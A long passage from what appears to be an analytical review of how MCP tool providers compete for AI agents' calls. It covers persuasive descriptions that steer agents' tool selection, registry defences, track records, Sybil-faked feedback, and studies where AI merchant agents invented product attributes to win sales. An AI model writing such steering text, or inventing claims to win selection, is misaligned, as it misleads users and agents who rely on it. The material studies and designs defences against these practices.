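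Even when agents know exactly what each tool does, providers may neglect minority needs. Suppose seven users want scheduling, three want attachments, and each of two providers can serve only one group. If both serve the larger group, they get an average of 3.5 users each, and neither gains by switching to the smaller group. Only seven of the ten users get what they need. Economists measure this loss by the price of anarchy, the best possible total benefit divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. Here it is 10/7, or about 1.43.

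Yao and colleagues use the price of anarchy to assess platforms that show each user the K most relevant items. They conclude that competition among creators is efficient if the platform sets their incentives properly, but they assume that the platform's relevance score predicts how satisfied users will be. That assumption fails when weak tools can raise their scores by copying text. The price of anarchy then measures how close competition comes to the best achievable scores, which may have little to do with how well it serves users.

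A good new product can also make a market less diverse. In an example from Wei and colleagues, two platforms each choose one AI model to offer to two equally large groups of users. At first they choose different models, and the groups' scores are 0.90 and 0.80, an average of 0.85. Then a new model that appeals to both groups enters the market, and both platforms switch to it. The average falls to 0.84 because users no longer have the models that suited them best. The loss is small and the example concerns platforms, but a new all-purpose tool could similarly draw calls away from specialized tools until their providers withdraw them.

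### Who enters and who leaves

Anyone can publish an MCP server, so providers of weak tools can enter whenever it is profitable. Suppose ten tools, two good and eight weak, share traffic worth $1,000 a month. A good tool costs $80 a month to run and a weak one $20. If agents can't distinguish good tools from weak ones by their descriptions, each tool earns $100, so all ten make a profit. New weak tools then enter and reduce each tool's share. Once there are 13 tools, each earns about $77 and the providers of good tools lose money. After the good tools leave, weak tools can keep entering until there are 50 of them, each earning just enough to cover its $20 cost.

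This resembles Akerlof's market for used cars, except that new entrants help to drive out the good sellers. The example assumes that users keep sending the same number of requests even as more of them fail. If users gave up, traffic would shrink and weak providers would leave too. If agents could identify the two good tools, their providers would earn $500 each and the weak providers would have no reason to stay.

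Providers that don't depend on income per call may stay even if they lose calls to rivals. PayPal probably wouldn't withdraw its server because a rival tool won more calls, since the server brings business to its payment service. A volunteer who built a tool for personal use may keep it online without earning anything. The providers most likely to leave are independent businesses that spend money on quality and earn it back through usage fees, like many of those in the Apify store.

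Concentration can result from either quality or wording. In the Amazon markets, the most capable tool began with most of the calls and lost its lead when Gemini sellers wrote the descriptions. Calls were then less concentrated, but users were much worse off. A tool can also dominate because its wording happens to lead several popular models to choose it, which might occur because many models respond to descriptions in similar ways. A better new tool would then struggle to get enough calls to cover its costs.

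### Evidence from real tools

Most field studies of MCP look at servers at one point in time, so they don't show whether competition improves them. Wang and colleagues point out that a description may have been accurate when written and become outdated as the code changed, and they recommend following descriptions over time. Kraishan's study of the official registry compares versions, but it tracks what servers advertise, not how well they work.

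The condition of published servers gives some reason for concern. According to *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, most can't simply be launched and used. It cites one project that collected 64,611 servers and had AI agents repair them, after which 37,288 (58%) ran well enough to test. Some of the other 42% may have been abandoned, but others may just have needed a password or unusual software, so that share is not a rate of exit from the market.

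Studies that start with popular servers have the opposite problem, since they miss the tools that failed to attract users. Hasan and colleagues took their 103 servers from earlier benchmark studies, which required working servers, so abandoned projects are unlikely to explain their finding that most descriptions are poor. The finding suggests that even providers of working tools had put little effort into their descriptions by August 2025, when the sample ends. If so, the market may not have been under much competitive pressure yet, and its condition then isn't evidence of what years of such pressure would do to the tools.

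## What can a registry do about the text that agents read?

Providers can't easily agree among themselves to stop praising their tools, but a registry can impose one rule on all of them. It can reformat descriptions, remove praise, shuffle the list, add labels or refuse to list a tool. Wang tested several of these measures on language models.

### Fields instead of prose

In a preregistered study, Wang had GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini choose between a capable tool and one whose numeric limit was too small, such as the email tool that reaches only 3 recipients. The models saw the same facts in three formats. The first was ordinary prose, with praise for the weaker tool. The second had separate fields for the tool's function, its limit and the provider's sales text. The third left out the sales text. The table shows how often each model chose the capable tool in the main tasks.

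| What the model read | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Prose with praise for the weaker tool | 49% | 89% |
| Fields, with the praise in a field of its own | 75% | 87% |
| Fields without praise | 88% | 100% |

Fields helped nano mainly by weakening the praise. In prose without praise, nano already chose the capable tool 84% of the time, so putting the numbers in fields did not make them much easier to compare. Fields alone made no clear difference for mini, whose whole gain came from removing the praise. On the two sealed tasks with numeric limits, nano improved from 69% to 94%, while mini made no mistakes in any format.

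Nano still often chose wrongly on file-management tasks, which mixed megabytes and gigabytes. It chose correctly in 28% of trials when descriptions were written in prose that praised the tool, and in 70% when they contained only fields. Wang recommends stating limits in the units that tasks use. If a registry stored limits as numbers, ordinary software could discard unsuitable tools before the model chooses, as long as the agent could work out what the request needs.

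Wang filled in the fields truthfully, but in a real registry the providers would fill them in. The sellers in Tang and colleagues' markets mostly inflated the list of data their tools returned, so a form with separate fields would have contained the same false claims. Wang notes that registries would also have to verify the fields, but the study did not test verification.

### When wording can't affect the choice

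Wang proves what would happen if a registry put every description into the same neutral form and shuffled the list. With N identical tools, each would get a selection share of 1/N whatever its provider wrote. A provider's payoff would then be

r/N − c(q)

where r is the value of all the traffic and c(q) the cost of the wording. Rewriting adds a cost and brings in nothing, so the only equilibrium is for every provider to keep its plain description. In the example with ten providers and $1,000 of traffic, each would get $100 without rewriting and $99 if it spent $1 on a rewrite.

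Providers would save little, because AI has made rewriting descriptions so cheap. The effect on users matters more, but the proof can't be used to judge it because it assumes that all tools work equally well. When tools differ, making their descriptions identical also hides which ones can do the job. In the Amazon markets, identical descriptions would have left buyers choosing at random, which would have harmed them about as much as the Gemini sellers did.

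Erasing the differences between descriptions can help or hurt, depending on which tools have the more attractive text. In the hypothetical registry with two good tools and eight weak ones, it would cut task success from 50% to 26% if the good tools had the more attractive descriptions, but raise it from 15% to 26% if the weak tools did.

A registry would do better to remove the praise and keep the facts, as Wang recommends. The line between them isn't always clear. "Actively maintained" sounds like praise, but a registry could check it against the date of the last update. Without praise, providers would compete on the remaining facts, which helps users if a provider raises its tool's actual limit but hurts them if it only changes the number in the description.

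The registry also has to control the text that agents read. Under MCP, that text comes from the provider's own server, so a registry could edit its listings without changing what the agent reads. Software between the server and the agent would have to do the editing. Model Context Protocol (2025) expects companies to run private registries that draw on the official one and adapt providers' self-reported information before passing it on. A company could remove praise at that point.

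### Shuffling the list

Random order stops a provider from gaining a lasting advantage from its place in the list, but it doesn't make any single choice better. Wang ran every trial in both orders, so nano's 49% success rate with praised prose is already roughly what a shuffled list would produce. Tang and colleagues also shuffled their lists, but this did not protect buyers from the Gemini sellers.

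Better descriptions reduce how much the order of tools affects an agent's choice. In the trials with numeric limits, nano chose the capable tool 71 percentage points more often when it was listed second than when it was listed first. When the descriptions used fields and contained no praise, that gap fell to 20 points.

A random order discards whatever the registry knows about the tools' quality. The registry could limit this loss by shuffling only tools that it considers equally suitable.

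### Labels and warnings

A registry could instead leave the text alone and tell the agent to be careful with it. In exploratory trials, Wang attached either a "Sponsored" label or a three-star rating as a "commercial partner" to a sales-heavy description. A third version warned the agent in its instructions that some tools were commercial partners. The table covers three kinds of consumer task.

| Model | Chose the sales-heavy tool with no notice | Change with label | Change with rating | Change with warning |
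|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | −3 points | −13 | +1 |
| o4-mini | 99% | −34 | −42 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | −26 | −32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 85% | −27 | −13 | +3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | −29 | −15 | −12 |

The label worked on four of the five models, but all except Claude still chose the sales-heavy tool more than half the time. Only Claude responded clearly to the warning. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the trials covered so few kinds of task. When Wang allowed for differences between tasks, several effects, including the label's effect on Claude, were no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

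A weaker advantage may still be enough to keep providers writing sales text. Nano chose the labelled tool about 58% of the time, which corresponds to a κ of about 1.4. At that κ, each provider in the ten-provider game would pay up to a quarter of an equal share for the rewrite, far more than an AI rewrite costs. With Claude, the labelled tool's share fell to 34%, so a provider would gain by keeping its description plain. A registry that serves many models can't rely on all of them to react as Claude did.

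Labels can also mislead. "Sponsored" normally means that somebody paid for a listing. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* found that AI shopping agents penalise listings with sponsored tags, which would hurt users when the sponsored tool is the best one available. Wang also cites evidence that an agent's treatment of sponsored listings depends on who its instructions say its client is.

### Paying for facts as well as punishing tricks

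Another weakness of penalties for suspicious text is that writers can adapt to them. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) models this as a repeated game for AI search engines, where web pages compete for citations. In each round, a publisher sees how the search engine treated manipulation last time and rewrites its pages. The search engine then compares the pages before and after, tries to infer the publisher's method and adjusts its defence.

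In one simulation, a publisher used a program to rewrite its pages over five rounds, and the search engine's only defense was to warn its language model about manipulation. The pages accumulated unsupported claims, and both their quality and the usefulness of the search engine's answers fell below what they would have been without the rewriting.

Xu and colleagues explain why a search engine may not punish manipulation harder. Each page has a quality q and an amount of manipulation m, and the search engine chooses a penalty α for each unit of m. With some of their constants grouped together, the best penalty is

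α* = max{0, (B − kρ) / C}

Here B measures how much manipulated visibility a small penalty would remove, and ρ is the correlation between quality and manipulation. The constant k reflects the harm from demoting good pages by mistake, and C reflects how quickly further increases in the penalty stop being worthwhile. Suppose B is 0.6 and both k and C are 1. The best penalty is then 0.6 if quality and manipulation are uncorrelated, 0.2 if their correlation is 0.4, and zero if their correlation is 0.6 or higher. When the best pages are also the most heavily optimised, punishing optimisation pushes good pages down, so the search engine does better with no penalty.

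A penalty also gives the publisher no profitable way to improve. Xu and colleagues therefore add a verifiable-content reward. A language model counts the facts, figures and named sources that a rewrite makes more prominent and that the original page supports. In their earphones example, battery life, sweat resistance and weight count because the original page mentions them. "Expert-recommended" and "industry-leading" don't. The page's new suspicion score is

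new score = old score − λ × min(c_max, cₙ × n)

where n is the number of supported facts, cₙ the credit for each, c_max a cap and λ the strength of the reward. With λ = 1, an old score of 0.5, a credit of 0.1 per fact and a cap of 0.4, three facts lower the score to 0.2, and ten lower it only to 0.1. The search engine puts less suspicious pages earlier in the text that the answering model reads, but does not remove any page.

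### What the reward achieved

Xu and colleagues tested the reward on shopping, factual and research questions, with up to 1,000 questions in each set and five pages per question. They compared it with three defences: warning the model, removing suspicious pages, and deleting stock promotional phrases. Let g₀ be the visibility of the publisher's pages before any rewriting, gₐ their visibility after rewriting with no defence, and g_d their visibility once the defence applies. The study scores a defence by

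Net = (gₐ − g_d)/gₐ + (g_d − g₀)/g₀

The first term is the share of the rewritten pages' visibility that the defence removes, and the second is the publisher's gain or loss compared with the start. The table gives results for shopping questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

| Defence | Visibility taken away | Publisher's change from the start | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 2.7% | −2.0% | 0.7 |
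| Removing suspicious pages | 50.2% | −50.8% | −0.6 |
| Deleting stock phrases | −1.0% | 0.0% | −1.0 |
| Verifiable-content reward | 14.4% | +2.2% | 16.6 |

The reward had the highest Net in all nine combinations of the three question sets and three answering models. It beat the next-best defence by 2.2 to 24.1 points, with an average of 12.1. Publishers' visibility always stayed within 5% of where it started.

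Those 12.1 points don't measure how much users gained, because Net also depends on how well the rewriting worked before the defence applied. The figures in the table imply that, if visibility started at 100, rewriting under the reward would have raised it to about 119 without a defence, and the defence brought it down to 102. Under the warning, rewriting raised it only to about 101. A search engine that ignored the rewrites made under the reward would have scored about 19, more than the reward did.

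Direct ratings of quality are better evidence. On shopping questions, an AI judge gave the rewritten pages an average of 0.760 under the reward and 0.724 under the warning. The answers that users received were only slightly better under the reward, scoring 0.520 against 0.506.

Removing parts of the mechanism showed that it needs both the penalty and the reward. Without the suspicion penalty, publishers kept manipulating and still received credit, and Net turned negative. Net stayed near zero without the reward, and also when the search engine showed the answering model which facts had support but did not reorder the pages.

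Xu and colleagues also told the publisher exactly how the reward worked and let it optimise against the rule. Net fell but stayed far above its level with a warning alone. This result is encouraging for a registry, which would probably have to publish its rules. A publisher that wants more credit still has to highlight facts that the original page supports, and those can help a reader.

But it matters which facts a registry rewards and what evidence it uses to check them. Most additions that appealed to authority could not be verified, so rewarding them would have encouraged invented endorsements. In another test, the publisher created an outside "support page" to back up its false claims. When the checker relied on that page instead of the original, it missed a substantial share of the unsupported claims.

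### Why agreement with an earlier text is not enough for tools

Registries could also compare old and new text fairly easily. According to Model Context Protocol, a provider can't change the information attached to a version in the official MCP Registry after publishing it. The provider has to publish a new version to change a description, so the old text remains available.

But an old description is weak evidence of what a tool does. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a false statement on the original page can earn credit when a rewrite repeats it. Suppose the provider of the contact database had described it as a product scraper from the beginning. A rewrite that listed "price, rating and bestseller rank" more prominently would earn credit for three supported facts, even though every call for product data would still fail.

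The reward also gives no credit for honest improvements to a tool. If the email provider raises its limit from 3 recipients to 500, nothing in the old description supports the new number, and the provider may even look suspicious for changing the text. A web page contains the information it offers, but a registry has to run a tool to find out what it can do. The reward could still discourage empty praise, but the registry would need audits or records of how tools perform to identify false claims.

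### What real registries require

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, which cover MCP servers in the directory shared by ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, forbid listings from comparing a product with others or making unverifiable claims. Tool names must not be promotional (examples to avoid include "pick_me" and "best"). Descriptions must match what the tool does and mention relevant limitations. They must not try to steer the model toward one provider's tools over another's, or encourage it to call a tool more broadly than the user's request warrants.

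These rules would exclude most of the wording that worked best in experiments, including "world-class" and the instruction to use a tool whenever possible. They would also require many providers to write more, since Hasan and colleagues found that about nine in ten descriptions didn't adequately state the tool's limitations.

Anthropic has similar rules for its directory of connectors, its name for the MCP servers listed there. Each description must precisely match what the tool does and must not promise features that the tool lacks. Anthropic also rejects descriptions that promote products and services or interfere with Claude's use of other tools. By default, it lists a connector after an automatic compliance scan. Only connectors that it selects for a slower "Verified" review get a functional test of each tool.

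The official MCP Registry is much more permissive. Its maintainers remove spam, malware, illegal content and servers that don't work, but keep low-quality ones. Their examples of spam include a description full of marketing copy attached to unrelated software, but not ordinary praise for a working tool. They tell users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation" and leave stricter checks to other registries. When they remove a server, they usually mark it as deleted but keep its information accessible, so every service that copies the registry has to act on the mark.

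Apify, whose store supplied the tools for Tang and colleagues' markets, requires descriptions to be relevant and up to date. Its September 2026 terms also forbid providers to copy a rival's description. The Gemini sellers that gave six tools the same opening sentence would probably have broken that rule. Apify tests tools automatically and can remove one that has lacked its declared functions for 30 days. The provider earns nothing from a tool while it is faulty. If a provider breaks the terms, Apify can also impose a penalty of up to the provider's whole unpaid balance.

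There is little public evidence of how strictly registries enforce their rules on wording. In an FAQ, Anthropic attributes 30% of rejections to missing tool annotations, which are labels that show, for example, whether a tool can delete data. Software can detect a missing annotation much more easily than an exaggerated claim. Apify's best-documented enforcement problem is fraudulent reviews, and its *Update to Store Publishing Terms and Acceptable Use Policy* announced tighter rules after an influx of them.

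### How much enforcement would be enough

Unlike competing providers, a registry can punish a single offender without hurting the rest. In the earlier example, ten providers share $1,000 of traffic, with κ = 10. If all of them obey a ban on praise, each earns $100 a month. If a dollar next month is worth 99 cents today, that stream of income is worth $10,000 to each provider.

A provider that breaks the ban alone earns $526 a month until the registry catches it. If the registry then removes it for good, and the chance of being caught in any month is p, breaking the ban is worth

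526 / (1 − 0.99 × (1 − p))

This is less than $10,000 when p is above about 4%. Even occasional checks could therefore keep an obedient market obedient.

A ban on praise is harder to enforce in a market where every provider already uses it. A provider that obeys alone earns only $11 a month, while one that uses praise earns $100 a month until the registry removes it. If new providers replace those that leave, the registry has to catch about 8% of offenders a month before obeying becomes worthwhile. At a detection rate of 6%, the ban would hold only if providers started out obeying it. A new registry may therefore find it easier to ban praise from the start than to add the rule later.

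These figures assume that removal is permanent. If a provider can return the next day under another name, it loses almost nothing. Identity checks make this harder. OpenAI accepts plugins only from verified people or organisations, and Apify checks providers' identities before it pays them. Harsher penalties also do more harm to providers that a registry punishes by mistake.

### What the registry itself earns

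A registry's income may not depend on whether users get what they need. Apify keeps 20% of the fees for a tool and pays the provider the other 80%, minus the cost of running the tool on Apify's computers. If users pay $10 in fees and the computing costs $1, the provider gets $7, and Apify gets $2 plus the $1 for computing.

A registry that takes a commission earns more when agents choose expensive tools. At a 20% rate, it earns $2 from a tool that charges $10 and $0.80 from one that does the same job for $4. It may also earn two commissions when an agent pays for a useless result and then tries another tool. In the long run, users who keep paying for failures may leave, so the registry has some reason to protect them.

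Apify's *Actor quality score* combines reliability, popularity, user feedback, clear pricing and several other measures, including whether a tool's title, description and documentation agree. Its published ranking criteria therefore don't simply favour high fees. Tools with higher scores also tend to rank higher in the search that outside AI agents use, so providers have a reason to improve whatever that search rewards. Some already sell help with this. Helvick's *Apify Actor Discoverability & SEO Audit* offers to check a listing and supply replacement text, from about 4 cents per audit. The audit's own listing shows only two users, so it is evidence that providers can buy such help, but not that demand is widespread.

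Selling places in the list would create a sharper conflict. Nano chose the first of two identical listings about 72 percentage points more often than the second. If the two tools' traffic is worth $100 a month, a provider would pay up to $72 a month to be first instead of second. Random order would make the first place worthless, so a registry that sold places would have a reason not to shuffle its list. It might even gain by making descriptions uniform, since position would then be the main difference between tools.

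Wang knows of no tool registry that auctions positions as search engines do. Anthropic promises that its directory will never be "pay-to-play", and its policy bars most software that serves advertisements or paid product placements. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to the agents, so they could lose a subscriber over a bad tool, which brings their interests closer to the user's.

Companies that run registries have other interests too. OpenAI asks that plugins do something its products can't already do, which limits competition with its own features. Anthropic ranks connectors by usage, and OpenAI's *User Interaction* lists past usage as one of the signals that help ChatGPT decide which apps to bring up. Usage is a good guide if people keep returning to tools that work. But if agents call a tool because of how its description is worded, those calls can raise its rank and lead to more calls.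 OpenAI also offers better placement to plugins that are very useful in practice and have high user satisfaction, which are harder to achieve through wording alone.

The official MCP Registry is a community project, so it has less reason than a commercial registry to favour expensive tools or sell placement. But it can do little moderation and relies on other registries, some of them commercial, for most of the checking.

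## Can track records, audits and payments replace self-description?

Even with rules about wording, agents still rely on what providers write. A registry could instead log what happens when each tool is called and show agents the results. It could also penalise providers whose customers complain, or let users pay only when a call succeeds.

### What an execution record would hold

Tang and colleagues propose that stores show, next to each tool's description, which data fields the tool has returned. Their test runs are a model for such a record. For every question, they logged whether the tool returned the field, found the product but not the field, failed to find the product or stopped with an error. The record for the database of seller contacts would have shown no returned fields, regardless of its description.

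Even a crude track record would have helped. An agent that knew only each Amazon tool's overall success rate would have answered 92% of the questions by always calling the best tool, compared with a possible 98%. In a registry with more varied requests, no single tool would suit most of them, so agents would need more detailed records. Tang and colleagues did not test whether agents choose better when they see track records.

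*MCP-Flow* (2025) similarly proposes running the same tasks on several similar tools, stress-testing their speed and reliability, and ranking them by the results. In its experiments, leading agents chose about equally well among tools with clearly different purposes but had difficulty choosing among similar ones, because they relied on the descriptions.

### How many calls separate a good tool from a weaker one?

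Suppose a registry wants to know whether a tool succeeds 90% of the time or 60%. It makes test calls and accepts the tool if enough succeed.

| Test calls | Successes needed | Chance of rejecting a 90% tool | Chance of accepting a 60% tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 8% | 34% |
| 10 | 8 | 7% | 17% |
| 20 | 16 | 4% | 5% |

About 20 calls are enough to keep both errors near 5%. For other success rates p and q, the number needed is roughly

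n = [1.645 × (√(p(1 − p)) + √(q(1 − q))) / (p − q)]²

Telling a tool that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 85% of the time takes about 470 calls. Testing can therefore weed out bad tools with few calls, but ranking good ones takes many.

Tang and colleagues paid about 1.5 cents per run. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* counted 24,135 servers. Testing one tool on each at that price would cost about $7,200 with 20 calls per tool and $170,000 with 470. The total would be higher because many servers offer several tools and the registry would have to repeat the tests whenever a server changed. Tools that send emails or move money also need a safe copy to test on. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* reports that some servers require a login even to see their list of tools, so the registry would need an account with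 each of those servers.

If the registry pays for the tests, it will probably pass the cost on through fees. A provider that recognises the test calls could give them better service than ordinary ones, so the registry would have to make test calls look like real traffic or use records of real calls instead.

### Who tries a new tool first?

A registry can learn about tools from real calls at almost no cost, but users bear the failures, and a new tool has no calls to learn from. *TRACER* (2026) describes a system that finds tools using logs of earlier successful tasks. Without such logs, it falls back on searching for tools by similarity of meaning. On those steps, showing the agent the whole registry instead would have raised accuracy by 38 percentage points on average.

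Somebody therefore has to try unknown tools. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) treats tool choice as a trade-off between trying options to learn about them (exploration) and using the best option found so far (exploitation). Suppose the best known email tool succeeds 80% of the time, and a new one is equally likely to be a 90% tool or a 60% tool. Sending 20 requests to the new tool causes one extra failure on average. If the registry then keeps the new tool only when at least 16 of those requests succeed, users can expect about 43 more successes over the next 1,000 requests than if they had stayed with the known tool.

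A user who expects to send only ten more emails would gain less than half a success from the same experiment, so the experiment isn't worthwhile for that user alone. A shared record makes it worthwhile for users as a group, but the first 20 users still take the risk unless the registry or the provider compensates them.

Operators could save money by discouraging agents from making trial calls. But *Toolcompass* (2026) reports that a training method that sharply reduced tool calls led to lower task success on unfamiliar applications than one that allowed more.

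### When the caller is to blame

A failed call isn't always the tool's fault. *Lightweight Tool Probing* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to open a file before reading it. Opening the file returns a code, called a handle, which the reading tool needs. If the agent passes the file's name instead, it gets an error, and a simple log would count this against the tool. A registry that logs real calls would have to distinguish failures caused by bad inputs from those caused by the tool, or it would penalise tools that happen to attract weaker agents or harder requests.

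Mao and colleagues reduce such mistakes by letting a model try out an isolated copy of a set of tools and saving the raw responses. During later tasks, the agent sees up to three short excerpts from those responses at each step. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, this raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate from 41.75% to 49.75%. Token use rose 9%, including the 8.18 million tokens used in preparation, or about 10,000 for each of the 800 tasks. When they repeated the comparison with fresh trials, the gain was 6.3 percentage points.

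The experiment shows that evidence of what tools return helps agents use them, but the agents did not have to choose between rival tools. The benefit also depends on who collects the evidence, because if providers supplied the sample responses, they could pick flattering ones.

### Faked usage and feedback

A provider can also call its own tool thousands of times with easy requests. On Apify, which keeps 20% of fees, 1,000 fake calls at 1 cent each would cost the provider $2 in commission plus computing, and it would get the other $8 in fees back.

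In a Sybil attack, someone creates many false identities to influence a system. *Anduin* (2026), which studies markets where agents pay for services on a blockchain, puts the cost of manipulating the median reputation in active marketplaces at $0.0027. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined agents registered on public blockchains under a standard called ERC-8004. On Ethereum, 81% of the valid agents that offered a service had received feedback that the paper flagged as Sybil activity. Among those that also had other feedback, removing the flagged entries lowered the median score by 15.9 points. On Base, another of these blockchains, fake feedback seemed to go to registered agents indiscriminately, rather than mainly to the most credible ones.

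*Anduin* proposes to rate a provider by tracing payments outward from the providers that a buyer already uses, so fake accounts that pay only each other have little influence. But an honest newcomer may also start with few connections, so this defence could make it harder for new tools to get started. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying every agent's identity to a verified person or organisation, much as websites ask for a phone number or credit card. That would make fake feedback more expensive, but somebody would have to check the identities.

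### Penalties based on complaints

Sometimes a registry can't verify whether a tool did what its description promised and must rely on user complaints. Yang and colleagues, in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a reputation penalty for such cases. They tested it in a simulated market for products, not tools, where AI merchants wrote the listings and the platform never learned which claims were true. Each merchant saw some of its product's true attributes and its rivals' listings.

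The first remedy tested was asking for honesty, in six different wordings. Merchants told to win at all costs still invented between 43% and 93% of the attributes they added, depending on the model and the wording, compared with 82% to 99% without any request for honesty. A warning that described the reputation penalty worked best on the two proprietary models, cutting the rate to 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 48% for GPT-4.1-mini, but the rate stayed above 70% for the two open models.

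In the tool market, by contrast, a single sentence about honesty nearly eliminated the damage done by Gemini 3.8 Flash sellers. That model is newer, and its sellers had a real output record to describe and no instruction to win by any means necessary. Any of these differences might explain the different result.

The penalty that Yang and colleagues propose is

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here D is the share of customers who complain, τ is a tolerance for mistaken complaints, and r is the seller's reputation on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant c sets the overall severity of the penalty, and λ sets how much it rises with reputation. In the simulations, about 5% of satisfied buyers complained by mistake and τ was 7.5%, so an honest seller faced no penalty on average. A seller with a 20% complaint rate would be penalized for the 12.5 points above the tolerance. With λ at 3.6, the penalty is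 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with none. The penalty rises with reputation because buyers check trusted sellers less carefully, so fewer of those sellers' lies lead to complaints.

Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89% when Yang and colleagues removed the tolerance. The platform can estimate the rate of mistaken complaints from the sellers with the fewest complaints, as long as honest sellers are the largest group. This estimate could fail in markets like those with Gemini sellers, where exaggeration was normal.

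The penalty alone barely changed what the merchants wrote. They became more honest only when, after their score fell, they also received a note asking them to reconsider their behavior. Combined with memory, the note reduced the share of invented attributes by about 60 percentage points for the open models and by 17 and 34 points for the proprietary ones. In a real registry, the provider controls its seller agent's instructions and could leave the note out. The penalty would still divert sales from dishonest sellers, but Yang and colleagues compared the penalties using merchants that received the note, so the results may look better than they would without it.

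Customers do the checking here, so some have to be misled before the penalty takes effect. A seller can also limit its lying enough to stay within the tolerance. One that calculated this limit perfectly would mislead 2.3% of buyers. AI merchants told to attempt this lied too much and lost reputation, but still misled 24% to 35% of buyers. Rivals might also file false complaints, and the study leaves collusion among merchants for later work.

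Complaints about tools could be less reliable, because users may not notice a failure that their agent has worked around.

### Paying only for results

Users could also leave the risk of failure with the provider. Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues explain in *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (2009) why users must then wait for the outcome before paying. In their example, a film company values a finished rendering job at 300 and can hire one of three contractors.

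| Contractor | Cost | Chance of success | Expected value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 2 | 150 | 90% | 120 |
| 3 | 200 | 100% | 100 |

A Vickrey auction normally gets contractors to state their true costs. The lowest bidder wins but receives the second-lowest bid, so its own bid affects only whether it wins. In this case contractor 1 would win and receive 150, although contractor 2 is the best choice.

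The company could also ask contractors for their success rates, choose the offer with the highest expected value minus cost, and pay the winner for the value it appears to add over the next-best offer. Contractor 1 would claim that it always succeeds. Its offer would appear to be worth 200, and it would receive 300 − 120 = 180, a profit of 80. It loses nothing by exaggerating because it is paid whether or not it succeeds.

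A mechanism by Porter and colleagues, which Ramchurn and colleagues build on, solves this by settling payment after the work, based on whether it succeeded. Contractor 1 would receive 180 if it succeeded but pay 120 if it failed. On average it would get 30, less than its cost of 100, so it no longer wants to win by lying. If contractor 2 wins honestly, it receives 200 for success and pays 100 for failure, which averages 170 and leaves a profit of 20.

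This is stronger than a refund because a provider that fails loses its fee and also has to pay a penalty. A registry would probably have to collect deposits, which are harder for small providers to afford.

Both sides also have to agree on what counts as success. In another example from Ramchurn and colleagues, a contractor believes its images are good enough for a feature film and the customer disagrees. Their mechanism therefore combines all participants' estimates of each contractor's reliability instead of relying only on the contractor's own.

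An AI judge could settle such disputes cheaply, but a provider might then write its tool's output to impress the judge. Della Penna (2026) argues in *Beyond Self-Resolution* that a provider's report may influence who gets a job but should not influence the verdict that determines the provider's pay. In an agent marketplace, that verdict could come from execution logs, hidden tests or later audits.

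Della Penna also calculates how much influence a system can tolerate. If a provider's report can shift the probabilities of the verdicts by at most ε, and its pay varies by at most L between verdicts, the advantage of being honest shrinks by at most 2Lε. For example, if pay varies by $10 and the report can shift the probabilities by 5 percentage points, honesty is guaranteed to remain the better choice only if its advantage was more than $1 to begin with. Larger payments don't solve this, because the reward for swaying the judge grows in proportion. Settling a random share of cases by an independent check helps by reducing the provider's influence.

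### Providers that cut corners

After winning a call, a provider might save money by returning an old price instead of fetching the current one. Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2026), in *Matching Tasks to Agents*, study contracts for cases like this, where the customer can see the result but not the effort. The provider receives a payment α if the task succeeds and nothing otherwise. If making an effort costs c and succeeds with probability p, it is worthwhile only when

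α ≥ c/p

For the three contractors above, that minimum is 200, 167 and 200. A contractor's incentives depend only on this ratio, even though the contractor's cost and success rate are both private. The customer still cares about the success rate. Contractors 1 and 3 both need a payment of 200, but the company would make an expected profit of 50 with contractor 1 and 100 with contractor 3.

Bollini and colleagues show how to compute the best contract for a single task when the customer knows what types of provider are likely. Because each provider's actual type is private, the customer may still make much less profit than it would if it knew every provider's type. With N providers and K possible types for each, it can always secure at least 1/(NK) of that profit, but in the worst case it can't do much better. With ten providers and three possible types for each, the guarantee is one thirtieth.

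When there are several tasks, there may be no best mechanism, because the customer can keep increasing its profit by making some assignments rarer and paying more for success in them. This result may matter less for tools, because it assumes that each provider can take on only one task, whereas a tool can serve many users at once. Bollini and colleagues ran no experiments.

Under these contracts, the customer doesn't have to monitor the provider's effort but still has to check the results. The contracts could also encourage providers to accept easy requests and turn down hard ones. That would help users if another tool could handle the hard requests, but otherwise it would leave them with no tool for those requests.

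### Auditing a provider's predictions

Agents could choose better if each provider predicted how likely its tool was to fulfil a particular request. But providers would have a reason to inflate these predictions, just as they inflate descriptions. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six AI agents that each retrieved content for the same query and reported how confident they were that it was relevant. The two that reported the highest confidence were selected.

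When selection was the only reward, reported confidence rose by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 95.8% of the agents that could cross the cutoff by exaggerating did so. Zhou and colleagues then added a payment based on the Brier score, which rewards accurate probabilities. With a report r and an outcome y of 1 for success or 0 for failure, the score is

1 − (r − y)²

If the Brier payment were the only payment, an agent would do best by reporting its true confidence. But exaggerating by d lowers the expected score by only d². An agent that is 70% confident and needs to report 76% to be selected loses 0.0036, which the benefit of selection can easily outweigh. With the Brier payment, 51.6% still crossed the cutoff.

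Their solution cancels the benefit of being selected, charges each agent for the value lost when it displaces others, and pays for accuracy after random audits. When the agents could look up the expected payoff of each possible report, 0.8% crossed the cutoff, compared with 75.3% under the Brier payment alone. A simpler scheme without the displacement charge did nearly as well, at 2.1%, and selected the right agents more often.

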